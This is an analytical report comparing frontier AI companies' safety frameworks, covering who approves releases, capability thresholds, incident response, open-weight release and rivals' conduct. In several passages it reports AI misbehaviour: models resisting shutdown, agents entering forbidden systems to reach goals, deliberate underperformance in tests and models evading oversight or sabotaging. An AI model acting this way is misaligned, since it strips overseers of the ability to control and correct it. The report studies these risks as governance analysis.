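DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that about 90 people who worked on AI responsibility were to move from DeepMind to Google's global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy, in early September 2026. Some staff feared that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds that they also worried about losing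 access.

Reviewers can be more independent when they work apart from the model builders, but these reviewers would move closer to the people who defend the company in public. They would also still need access to unreleased models, and Google's reason for the 2024 move was that such teams work better near the builders.

At about the same time, in August 2026, Demis Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up* reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the division's chief technology officer, now leads it. The framework states no role for the chief executive, so outsiders can't tell whether the change affected who approves a release.

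### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, a short document that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google called the release experimental and said it would publish the card when the model was generally available. It published a brief card in mid-April, but critics said the card had too little detail to show whether the company had followed its framework. Fuller test results came later that month.

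In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the transparency promises it made at the Seoul summit. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers had examined the model. But outside testing doesn't resolve a complaint about publication. The "experimental" label was also a weak defence, because Google had opened the model to non-paying users within days, and a model's risk depends on who can use it, not on its label. The missing results had practical importance because this was also the model that had set off the alert for cyberattacks.

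Google has since published its documentation sooner and in more detail. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated 1 August, the day Google released the model. That November, Google published a separate Frontier Safety Framework report for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind now says it publishes full evaluation results in safety reports and summarises them in model cards. The criticism may have helped, but Google also had a legal reason to improve, because SB 53's reporting duties began in January 2026.

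It is still difficult to tell whether the documents informed Google's decisions. For example, DeepMind researchers produced a safety case in 2025, but the published evidence does not show whether Google used it to decide whether to release Gemini 2.5 or if it was only research.

### Gemini 4 Argon

On 30 September 2026 Google announced that it would, for now, give only selected users access to its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The framework treats small private releases as less risky and allows Google to skip the full assessment for them, provided that the governance function would accept the risk even if the model had reached a threshold.

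Google published its assessment of Gemini 4 Argon in October. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced the company's approach on the 13th. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers all the framework's risk areas, with independent testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. In the weapons tests, Google also considered whether the model had recognised that it was being tested or had deliberately done badly. A separate alignment assessment looked for cheating and for actions beyond what the model had been asked to do.

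Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. These findings suggest that Argon was below the critical levels for acceleration and automation, and so did not need the stronger security that Google recommends at those levels.

Outsiders would struggle to dispute the finding on acceleration, because Google has never specified how much faster than historical rates counts as "substantially". Anthropic's threshold of double speed at least gave METR a figure to check. Google also promises to involve outsiders only "as needed". The GovAI researcher recommends that Google commit to specific occasions for outside review, as Anthropic has, and publish something like Anthropic's Risk Reports.

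## Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

Unlike Google, Meta gives the job titles of the executives who decide whether to release a model. Microsoft and Amazon leave the decision to groups of senior leaders, and xAI, which now operates as SpaceXAI, does not say who decides. All four companies have procedures for incidents, but none identifies the person who would lead the response.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* dates from 7 April 2026. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which shares its title with OpenAI's compliance document, dates from February. xAI's current framework (2026) took effect on 30 June. Amazon published its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* in early 2025 and does not appear to have replaced it. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) were still using it in January to evaluate Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite model.

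| | What triggers action | Who approves a release | Who owns prevention | Who handles incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | The model could contribute substantially to a catastrophe | Chief AI Officer, and possibly the Director of Alignment and Risk alone | Director of Alignment and Risk, under the Chief AI Officer | A global incident programme with no stated leader |
| Microsoft | Strong results on general tests, then a high or critical rating | Executive Officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Not stated | Incident policies with no stated owner |
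| Amazon | The model reaches one of three thresholds | Senior leadership | The team developing the model | Security teams for attacks and abuse; no stated owner for other AI incidents |
| xAI | The company judges the risk unacceptable | Not stated | "Risk owners", whom it does not identify | The same risk owners watch for incidents; no stated leader |

### How Meta works back from a catastrophe

Meta starts with the catastrophes it wants to prevent, which it selects using four tests that closely resemble OpenAI's tests for a Tracked Category. For each catastrophe, Meta's staff and sometimes outside experts write threat scenarios, which are chains of events that could lead to it. They then list the abilities a model would need to play a part in these scenarios, and testers look for those abilities.

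In the pathogen example, the outcome would be the spread of known, medium-impact weapons to people with low or moderate skills. In one threat scenario, a small group gains enough scientific ability to carry out complex laboratory work. The relevant model abilities include graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry, and explaining technical material to untrained people. If the model has these abilities, Meta tests whether it could "substantially contribute" to the scenario as a whole.

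Meta starts with outcomes because they change less than the abilities of AI models, so the framework should stay relevant for longer. The method also directs attention to whether a model would help an attacker in practice, which exam scores alone can't show. Its main weakness is that scenarios nobody has imagined go untested. Meta acknowledges this and holds periodic workshops to look for new scenarios.

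Meta treats loss of control differently because many of the catastrophes it could lead to are hard to foresee. The outcomes here are failures of Meta's own controls, in which the company can no longer judge a model's safety before release or can no longer monitor it in operation. One scenario is that AI development speeds up until new abilities appear faster than Meta can test for them.

Meta proposes a way to measure that acceleration. It would look for models mastering at least two new benchmarks in each of several fields within 18 months, each within six months of the benchmark's publication. Outsiders could check much of this from public results, whereas Google gives no figure for acceleration and most of the evidence on Anthropic's figure is private. Meta's measure could give false alarms, though, because models may master a benchmark quickly if it was too easy.

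### Meta's three risk levels

| Level | When a model reaches it | What Meta does |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | It has relevant abilities but could not contribute substantially to any threat scenario | Releases it, with safeguards that depend on the test results |
| High | Releasing it could contribute substantially to a threat scenario | Restricts access to the weights, and releases the model only if tested safeguards reduce the risk to moderate |
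| Critical | Developing it further could contribute substantially to a threat scenario, or releasing it would be an essential factor in one and Meta can't reduce that risk in the planned setting | Applies the same condition to release, and continues development only if the catastrophic risks are acceptable |

In the first version of Meta's framework, from February 2025, the instruction at the critical level was "Stop". It is now "Develop with Mitigations", but Meta still promises not to continue developing a critical model unless safeguards bring its risk down to moderate. Meta also made the higher levels easier to reach. The main test used to be whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, which almost no model would do if a rival had a similar one. Now a substantial contribution is usually enough.

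For models at the high risk level, Meta promises security controls to prevent theft of the weights. At the critical level, it promises these controls only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", even though the models are more dangerous.

Meta gives numerical thresholds for some of its tests. It provisionally rates a model high if the model solves at least 75% of the simple hacking challenges in any category, with ten attempts at each. Meta then won't release the model in the planned form until testers have tried it on realistic attacks. For biology, an illustrative criterion is that the model must respond safely to at least 80% of the questions in the BioTIER test set, and to at least 40% when testers use typical jailbreaks.

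Meta deserves some credit for publishing this minimum, since OpenAI publishes no such minimum for its safeguards. But it is very low. A model under attack could meet it while giving unsafe answers to more than half the questions, and a determined attacker needs to succeed only a few times. Meta also requires other evidence, and it may set a higher minimum where the risk is greater.

### Who decides at Meta

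Meta's Chief AI Officer oversees all testing and safeguards. The Director of Alignment and Risk, who reports to this officer, is responsible for carrying out the work, from the first risk assessment to the published report on each model. Together they assign the model's risk level. Meta also withholds some tests from the teams that train the model, so that those teams can't tune it to pass.

It is less clear who makes the final decision. In one passage of Meta's framework, the officer "or" the director may approve a release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards, but in another, a release needs the officer's approval. If the director thought the pathogen model was too dangerous and the officer disagreed, the officer would probably prevail, because the director reports to the officer. The framework doesn't describe any appeal to the board, which oversees compliance in general.

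Meta says it uses the lines-of-defence model, which Schuett could not find at the big technology companies in 2022. An internal governance team periodically reviews how the company manages risk. Meta's planned procedure for reporting breaches of its framework is flawed because it sends every report to this team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, with no exception for complaints about either executive. Anthropic, by contrast, lets employees take complaints about its Responsible Scaling Officer to a board member.

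Meta covers incident response in two sentences. It has a "comprehensive global incident response program" that finds incidents and reports critical ones "as appropriate", and it promises to update a model's published risk report after a major incident. It does not explain who declares an incident or who can withdraw a model, although a breakout at Meta in 2026 showed that the company could need to know this at short notice.

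### xAI's risk owners

xAI describes an approach of "designating risk owners", who are responsible for reducing particular risks in advance and for watching for critical incidents and imminent threats. This could be a better arrangement than a general promise that everyone shares responsibility. But the framework does not identify a single owner by name or job title, or state how many there are. It therefore doesn't show whether xAI has filled these posts or whether an owner can overrule the people who want to release a model.

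xAI's risk owners may learn of a threat from testing, automated alerts, employees, users or public posts on X, the social network where people use its chatbot Grok and where Grok's harmful outputs have spread. The company then investigates. If someone is using its systems in the event, it "may" revoke the accounts involved. If leaving a system on would "materially and unjustifiably" make harm more likely, it "may" shut the system down completely until it has a narrower solution. It may also review the event afterwards. xAI firmly commits only to reporting the event to the authorities, which the law already requires.

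xAI's plan includes the possibility of switching Grok off entirely, an option absent from the published policies of Anthropic and Google. But it has no rule for who would make that decision. If Grok had given a novice usable instructions for growing a pathogen, for example, someone would have to decide quickly whether the risk justified cutting off every user.

xAI is similarly vague about releases. It will develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin. This is stricter than its earlier policy in one respect, since METR did not count xAI among the developers with conditions for halting development in December 2025. But xAI has also become less precise. METR had noted its heavy emphasis on numerical benchmarks, and xAI (2025) still introduced the version of 31 December as an outline of "quantitative thresholds". The June text refers to risk tiers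 without defining them and contains no figures. The European Code, whose safety chapter xAI signed, calls for measurable tiers, so the company may define them in the fuller document that goes to the AI Office.

### Microsoft's two rounds of tests

Microsoft tests its most advanced models in two rounds. The first uses general benchmarks in areas such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering, because strong general abilities tend to come before dangerous ones. Microsoft runs this round during training, before release and at least every six months. It also tests any model from another company that it has fine-tuned (trained further) with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This matters because Microsoft builds many products on other developers' models.

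If a model does well, staff assess it more deeply, trying to draw out its full abilities, and rate it low, medium, high or critical for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. The pathogen model would rate high if it gave meaningful help to someone with a general scientific education, and critical if it made the task significantly easier for someone with little skill. In either case, Microsoft must reduce the risk to medium or low before release. If it can't, it promises to pause development and deployment.

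The first round saves effort but could miss a model with narrow expertise. A model with extra training in biology might do only moderately well on general reasoning benchmarks and still help someone make a pathogen. Microsoft plans to replace these benchmarks with more direct tests as the science improves.

The Executive Officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. They receive a recommendation with arguments that the safeguards are adequate and that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. They must also judge whether staff made a good-faith attempt to find the model's full abilities. This duty is useful because an executive who checks only the final score has no reason to ask how hard the testers tried. Experts independent of the development team decide whether to bring in outside testers, and the company's internal auditors and board oversee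 the process.

Microsoft doesn't say who is responsible for its safeguards. It lists the steps it takes after a serious incident, including investigation, reports to regulators and customers, repairs and a review, but not who takes them. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* mentions a central process for checking, before release, whether teams have dealt with the risks, which suggests that the teams do most of the prevention.

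### Microsoft's code of conduct for its models

In February 2026 Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the dangers it tracks, but it had not set risk levels for them and was still working out how to test for them. A model that resisted shutdown would therefore not automatically get a high rating. In September the company tried to address part of this problem through the model's design.

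Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* is a draft set of rules for how the company's models should behave. Gibson (2026) reports in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* that Microsoft published the code on 14 September and that it covers the in-house MAI models. In an interview for Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, compared the code to a constitution for future models.

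Microsoft's draft code ranks human control above a model's capability, its autonomy and completing its task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model must accept being shut down, and it must fail a task that it can't finish within the rules. The second rule addresses a common cause of trouble with AI agents, which often get into forbidden systems because doing so helps them reach an assigned goal.

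When Microsoft published its draft code of conduct, it had not yet used the document in training. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page draft is meant to guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond, so it will not prevent harm before then. Even afterwards, it will have the same weakness as Claude's constitution, because training on such a document may not carry over to unfamiliar situations.

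In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat an advanced AI model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or fall under someone else's control. He said an authorised person should always be able to stop the model in the middle of a task (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, 2026).

A model's willingness to accept shutdown works best alongside a switch that doesn't need its cooperation. Under the Australian aviation regulator's rules for bow-tie diagrams, a barrier must not depend on the thing it guards against. Willingness therefore doesn't qualify as a barrier against misalignment, because a misaligned model might not be willing. The switch does qualify, as long as the model can't tamper with it. Companies already treat trusted employees this way. They expect honesty, but also limit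 access, keep logs and can cancel a password. Microsoft's framework does not yet specify who the authorised person would be.

### Amazon's thresholds and security teams

Amazon sets a threshold for each of three dangers. A model reaches the first if it can reliably guide a non-expert through making and using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It reaches the second if it enables a moderately skilled attacker to discover valuable new software flaws and automate attacks on them. It reaches the third if it can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of models that pose severe risks.

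Amazon's thresholds are high. The pathogen model could make a novice much more likely to succeed, but if success were still unreliable, Amazon's framework would require no extra safeguards. Amazon has no intermediate step like Google's alert thresholds or Microsoft's medium rating.

At Amazon, the team that developed the model applies the safeguards. If a model crosses a threshold, the evaluators report to the senior vice-president for the development team, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership then approves the safeguards, reviews evidence that they work and makes a "go/no-go decision". Amazon doesn't specify whether these leaders are the three who receive the report or whether any one of them can block a release. Peter DeSantis leads the company's artificial general intelligence unit as a senior vice-president (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS unveils open-weight AI model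 Ergo*), so he is probably the senior vice-president who receives the report. Sending it to the security chief as well is sensible, because an executive who runs model development has an interest in a launch.

Amazon's rules apply to public release. The company doesn't promise to stop developing a dangerous model or to restrict how its own staff use one.

Amazon leaves much of its monitoring and response to teams that already protect its cloud business. Security staff in four operations centres work around the clock, handing over every six hours. Other teams track hackers, investigate employees' unusual access to sensitive material, and remove abusive customers. Every AI project must also pass a review by a central security team. Few AI developers could build an organisation like this from scratch. Its staff also get better practice from dealing with real attacks every day than they would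 from occasional drills.

But these teams' experience is mainly with intruders, fraud and stolen data. Amazon's model could give a novice dangerous instructions without anyone breaking in or any system failing. Somebody would need to know enough biology to see how serious the instructions were. Amazon mentions separate procedures for AI safety incidents, including fixing jailbreaks, but doesn't say who runs them.

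### Design rules, risk owners and open release

Microsoft's code follows similar documents from OpenAI (the Model Spec) and Anthropic (Claude's constitution). Meta goes further by making such rules part of its safety framework. It promises to publish a model spec that covers honesty, acceptance of shutdown and similar behaviour, to test its models against the spec, and to report the results. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework mentions adherence to a spec only as one possible safeguard. Meta also gives examples of minimum scores for behaviour, such as at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, for a model that can do two-hour software tasks. This is another low bar, but it means Meta would consider a model's tendencies as well as its abilities when deciding whether to release it.

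xAI's plan differs from the larger developers' published frameworks in giving each risk an owner both before and during an incident. OpenAI and Google don't publish an owner for each risk, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for the whole policy. As with the executives who own risks under the European Code, these owners could end up investigating their own decisions, so someone else should lead that work.

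Open release creates a problem that developers can't solve by defining staff roles well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their most capable models on their own servers, but Meta's framework allows for publishing a model's weights. Amazon published the weights of Ergo, a model for programming and office tasks, on 1 December 2026. Amazon (2026) advertises that customers can run Ergo on their own hardware and customise it with their own data.

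| Response to a dangerous answer | Model on the company's servers | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing it | Monitoring may detect it | The company depends on reports from outsiders |
| Closing the user's account | Stops that user, at least for a time | There may be no account to close |
| Improving the filter | Protects every user at once | Works only if the user runs the filter and updates it |
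| Retraining the model | Replaces the faulty version | Users can keep the old version |
| Withdrawing the model | Ends access | Stops new downloads from the company, but existing copies keep working |
| Warning the authorities | Can include logs and account details | Possible, but usually with less information |

Most of the work of preventing harm therefore has to happen before release. When Meta tests a model whose weights it might publish, it trains the model further on dangerous subjects to estimate the most that an attacker could get out of it. It also assumes that attackers can retrain the model to weaken its safeguards. Refusals offer little protection against attackers who can do this. If Meta applies its rules strictly, it should openly release a model only if the model lacks the dangerous ability or its safeguards survive retraining.

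Meta could also offer a model on its own servers first and publish the weights once several months of use had revealed the worst flaws. It promises to update its risk report when it publishes a hosted model's weights, but it doesn't require a waiting period first. It also doesn't discuss what it would do if someone found a serious danger in weights it had already published.

Amazon's framework has no separate rules for open release. One of its main reasons for protecting weights is that anyone who obtains them could remove the model's guardrails, and publishing the weights gives everyone that opportunity. By that reasoning, Amazon should not openly release any model that has reached one of its thresholds unless the safeguards survive retraining. Amazon tries to make its models resist malicious fine-tuning, which is one of the few protections on its list that would still apply to a copy of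 Ergo on someone else's computer.

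## Two hypothetical models under three frameworks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all test what a model can do and then decide what protection it needs, but the same model could be subject to a strict rule at one company and no rule at another. Two hypothetical models show where this happens.

The cyber model seems able to find unknown flaws in well-defended systems and write working attacks on them. The company wants to sell it, and its engineers want to use it to secure the company's own network. The research model will stay inside the company, where it does much of the work of building its successors. Since it arrived, AI progress at the company has been about three times as fast as before.

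### The cyber model

OpenAI would rate the cyber model Critical if it could attack many well-defended critical systems through previously unknown flaws without a person's help. The model would reach Google's critical level if its help with high-impact attacks added severe expected harm compared with a world without generative AI. A model that always needed a human operator could therefore reach Google's critical level without being rated Critical by OpenAI, if it made enough attackers more dangerous.

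Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no cyber threshold, so hacking skill alone would not trigger anything under it. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework instead has capability tiers for cyberattacks, as well as for weapons, sabotage and loss of control. The gap in the scaling policy is fairly new, since METR listed cyber operations among the threats covered by version 2.2. It also seems inconsistent with Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a proposal for new rules that lists cyber risk as one of four kinds of catastrophic risk.

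Anthropic's Risk Reports only have to cover the threats in its main policy, so they can leave out cyberattacks, which are in the compliance framework. Cyberattacks may then miss the scrutiny the reports receive from the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, who approve every report, and from any outside review the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests. However, SB 53's penalties apply most clearly to the compliance framework, so Anthropic's promises about cyberattacks may be easier to enforce than the promises about automated research that appear only in the main policy.

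None of the three companies waits for proof that a model is dangerous. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group weighs test scores alongside other evidence, and a forecast that a model will become Critical is enough to require extra safeguards during development. If a model might be underperforming on purpose, testers can use a cautious upper estimate of its ability. In August 2026, OpenAI acted on a real model, Astra, because it could not rule out Critical capability. Google's alert thresholds serve a similar purpose, and Google can base them on expert opinion as well as test results. Anthropic must discuss in its Risk Reports whether it has crossed each of its thresholds, but none of those thresholds covers hacking.

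The companies differ most over what they must do before release. Some of OpenAI's controls on development and internal use start at High, and it must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI can end the halt by writing the missing standards itself. The Safety Advisory Group reviews changes to the framework and the chief executive decides on them, subject to the board, so a chief executive who wants development to resume can approve the standard that allows it.

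Google states that its safeguards against misuse are "required only for external deployment". Its engineers could therefore use the cyber model without filters or a review of the misuse risk, as long as the weights were secure. If the model also reached the tracked level for misalignment, which concerns its ability to understand its situation and evade oversight, Google's governance function would have to accept the remaining risk before any high-risk internal use. Google's examples of such use include building internal security infrastructure, which is what the engineers want the model for. A skilled hacking model would probably be good at evading oversight too, so the difference between Google and OpenAI may be smaller in practice than the rule on misuse suggests.

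At Anthropic, too, the model's internal use could matter more than its hacking skill. The policy's misalignment threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and could plausibly carry out serious sabotage. A model that secured Anthropic's own network might qualify. Anthropic would then have to cover the model in a Risk Report, but the policy doesn't require any specific safeguards for it.

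To sell the model, Google would need a safety case, adequate security and approval from its governance function. It recommends only security level 2+, although it accepts that well-resourced states might want to steal such a model. It expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage, and thinks stricter security would hold back innovation too much. OpenAI would need safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but its 2025 framework lists none for a Critical model.

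The European Code, as METR quotes it, requires at least one risk tier that the model has not reached. The cyber model would already be in the top cyber tier of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which is defined in almost the same words as Critical. OpenAI would therefore also have to add a higher tier for Europe, unless it has defined one in the fuller document for the AI Office.

### The research model

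Each company would treat a threefold speed-up differently. OpenAI's threshold for Critical on speed requires a model to produce a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is the step from o1 to o3, which would take four weeks at that speed and so about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. The research model would need just under seven weeks, so it would probably rate High unless it reached Critical by qualifying as a superhuman research scientist.

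Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, or roughly ten weeks on the same scale, although Anthropic measures from a different baseline. The research model would cross it if automation plausibly explained much of the change and the trend seemed likely to accelerate further. Google requires progress to be "substantially accelerating from historical rates". A threefold speedup presumably qualifies, but Google gives no figure.

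Anthropic sets the lowest numerical threshold. Crossing it brings extra security work, monitoring and outside review, but the research can normally continue. OpenAI's threshold is much higher, but OpenAI would have to stop on reaching it. At threefold speed, the only safeguards OpenAI lists specifically for self-improvement are its High security controls. It may also require a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model can carry out a dangerous task over a long period without direction.

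Google is stricter about the research model's daily work. It classes automating AI research as high-risk internal use, so once the model reaches a critical level, researchers can use it for this work only if there is a safety case and the governance function accepts the remaining risk. Developing a model further requires only adequate security. This distinction is hard to apply here because the research model's daily work is developing Google's next model.

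A model also reaches Google's acceleration level only after it "has been used" to speed up progress. Anthropic counts a doubling that it either observes or expects, and OpenAI can act on a model's skill as a researcher before any speed-up appears. Google could still catch the model earlier through an alert threshold or its separate automation level, which a model reaches if it can do the work of "any team" at Google that improves AI. "Any team" could mean one team or every team. If it means one team, Google's bar is much lower than Anthropic's, which requires a model to do the work of the company's whole research staff. If it means every team, the two bars are close, except that Anthropic allows the AI to cost up to five times as much as the people.

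The public might never hear of a model that stays inside the company. Only Anthropic clearly promises to publish an analysis of such a model, and only if the model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. OpenAI promises to publish results for "major deployments" but does not specify whether internal use counts. Google's framework includes no promise to publish results. SB 53 requires developers to summarize risks from internal use, but the summaries go to California's emergency office rather than the public.

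OpenAI has since proposed a rule that would apply to the research model sooner. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The rule would not depend on a capability threshold. OpenAI was still working on the framework that would contain it.

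| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyber model:** trigger | Critical if it can attack many well-defended critical systems without people | No threshold in the main policy; cyber tiers in the compliance framework | Critical if its help with major attacks adds severe expected harm |
| Development and internal use | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards | No cyber rule in the main policy; Risk Report if serious sabotage is plausible | Adequate security; review of high-risk use only if it reaches a misalignment or AI research level |
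| Release | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk, but none listed for Critical | No cyber rule in the main policy | Safeguards, safety case and adequate security |
| **Research model:** trigger | High at threefold speed; Critical at fivefold | Double speed | "Substantially" faster progress, or automation of a team's work |
| Development and internal use | High security; halt only at Critical | Security projects, logging and alignment assessments; normally no halt | Safeguards, safety case and security before high-risk use; security alone for further development |
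| Release, if the company later sells it | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk | Published analysis if it is significantly more capable than earlier models | Safeguards, safety case and adequate security |
| **Both models:** evidence | Test scores and all other evidence; a forecast of Critical is enough for extra safeguards | The company's own assessment, argued in Risk Reports | Tests and expert judgement, with an alert before the critical level |
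| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An unnamed governance function |
| Outside review | If OpenAI thinks it warranted and testers are available | Compulsory for a heavily redacted report that covers the research model; otherwise if the Trust requests it | As needed |
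| Duty to publish | Results and reasons for "major deployments" | Risk Report every three to six months; separate analyses for some models | None in the framework |

OpenAI's column may soon change, since Axios reported in August that the company was rewriting its framework.

### How rivals' conduct affects the rules

A rival's release usually can't make a dangerous model look harmless in testing, because the companies measure several kinds of danger against fixed baselines from the past. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices in biology with the help they could get from the tools of 2021. Anthropic sets its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons against a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and Google sets its misuse levels against a world without generative AI. Rivals' releases matter later, when a company decides how much protection is enough.

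For example, suppose a rival releases a model as good at hacking as the cyber model, with filters that stop 60% of attacks. The company had planned not to release its own model until its filters stopped 95%.

OpenAI could lower its requirement under a clause on marginal risk, but it would first have to rigorously confirm what the rival had done. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they were stronger. A news report, *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), linked the clause to competitive pressure to release models quickly.

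Those conditions are fairly demanding, but OpenAI has another way to take rivals into account. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether any model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' models and what the public knows about their safeguards. OpenAI attaches none of the clause's conditions to this step, so the group could find weaker filters sufficient without OpenAI announcing a change.

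Google also considers other publicly available models when it decides whether a misuse risk is acceptable. If the rival's filters were less effective than Google's, Google could conclude that releasing the cyber model added little risk. It would not have to announce this conclusion or get special approval. But Google does not list rivals' models among the factors for accepting the risk of using or releasing the research model. This makes sense because a misaligned model inside Google is no safer if another company has one too. However, Google can match other companies' security for both models.

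Anthropic's rules on competitors can raise its standards as well as lower them. Appendix A of the Anthropic policy sets out three situations:

- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model over the automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
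- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety. It must then match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does.
- A competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. It must then make a significant effort to match the result, but need not delay.

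Only the last of these would apply to the cyber model. For the research model, the commitments to delay don't cover what may be the most likely situation, a close competitor with weak safeguards. Anthropic promises to "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it isn't obliged to pause.

If Anthropic relied on the rival's weak filters to justify a release, and marginal risk played a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust would have to approve it. If Anthropic also considered the risk from the whole industry high, its Risk Report would have to compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it had done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

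### The case for and against these clauses

The best argument for weighing rivals' conduct is that strict filters on one model may do little to stop criminals who can already use an equally capable model with weak filters. The strict filters still inconvenience security researchers and other legitimate users. A company that holds back alone may also lose customers, and influence over the industry, to a less careful rival. Companies under pressure will probably consider their rivals whether or not their frameworks mention them, so a written clause at least lets outsiders check the reasoning.

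One model is rarely a perfect substitute for another, though. A second model capable of hacking gives criminals another set of filters to probe and may find flaws that the first missed. Even if each release adds only a little risk, many releases together can add a lot. Companies also know less about their rivals' safeguards than about their own, and they have a commercial reason to assume those safeguards are weak.

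OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the other developer, but in the example it could meet that condition with filters that stopped 61% of attacks. If every company followed the same reasoning, the least careful one would set the standard for the others, which would need to be only slightly more careful.

These clauses are therefore easiest to defend for misuse of a released model that has a close substitute, and hard to defend for the research model, whose main danger comes from its use inside the company. Anthropic has the strongest checks on such arguments. Its board and the Trust must approve any decision that relies heavily on one, and if Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high, it must also explain the comparison with rivals in a published Risk Report. OpenAI's clause requires a public announcement but not board approval, and Google requires neither.

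Shared rules would reduce the need for such clauses. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for developers to act together, alongside government measures, to keep safety in step with capabilities. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI then proposed a series of common limits. Before going beyond each one, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate. OpenAI argued, much as Anthropic has, that a company holding back alone can fall behind its competitors. The proposal doesn't specify the exact limits or how a company would pass the check, and the existing frameworks already disagree on both.

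### What published comparisons measure

METR's December 2025 survey is the broadest comparison of what the frameworks contain. METR looked for nine elements in twelve companies' policies. All twelve had safeguards for deployment and some form of accountability, and eleven covered the security of model weights. Nine had capability thresholds, but only seven included a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. This last figure is worrying because a threshold does little good if the tests underestimate what the model can do.

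METR's count shows no differences between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because all three had all nine elements. It records only whether an element is present, so a firm promise counts the same as a loose one. It also used Anthropic's version 2.2 and Google's version 3.0, which have since been replaced. Stelling and colleagues graded the strength of the commitments, which gives a better idea of how much a framework requires, but their 2025 scores also predate Anthropic's rewrite and Google's tracked levels. The thresholds for the research model (double speed, fivefold speed and "substantially" faster) support the complaint in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that outsiders often cannot compare developers' thresholds.

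### Prevention, preparedness and response in the three texts

METR's nine elements do not include incident response, and the frameworks contain little about it. By a rough count, eight of the 21 pages in OpenAI's framework cover safeguards and the conditions for release, which are mainly prevention, and six cover thresholds and testing, which are preparedness. Its response material is a short paragraph on urgent reviews and scattered items such as on-call security staff and the time taken to fix a jailbreak.

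Anthropic's framework has a five-page table that combines thresholds with safeguards, and about five more pages on Risk Reports and their outside review. It mentions detecting and acting on misuse but has no incident plan. Google's framework devotes most of its 20 pages about equally to testing and safeguards. Its material on response consists of a few sentences about learning from incidents and a short passage on informing governments.

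OpenAI and Anthropic cover incident response mainly in the documents they wrote for regulators. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework devotes two of its 20 pages to incidents. Anthropic's compliance framework describes how the company would respond to a safety incident, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Google does not appear to have a separate compliance framework, so if its hypothetical cyber model attacked someone after release, the public would know Google's plan only from the few sentences it has published on response.

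## OpenAI's transfer of safety teams into its research division

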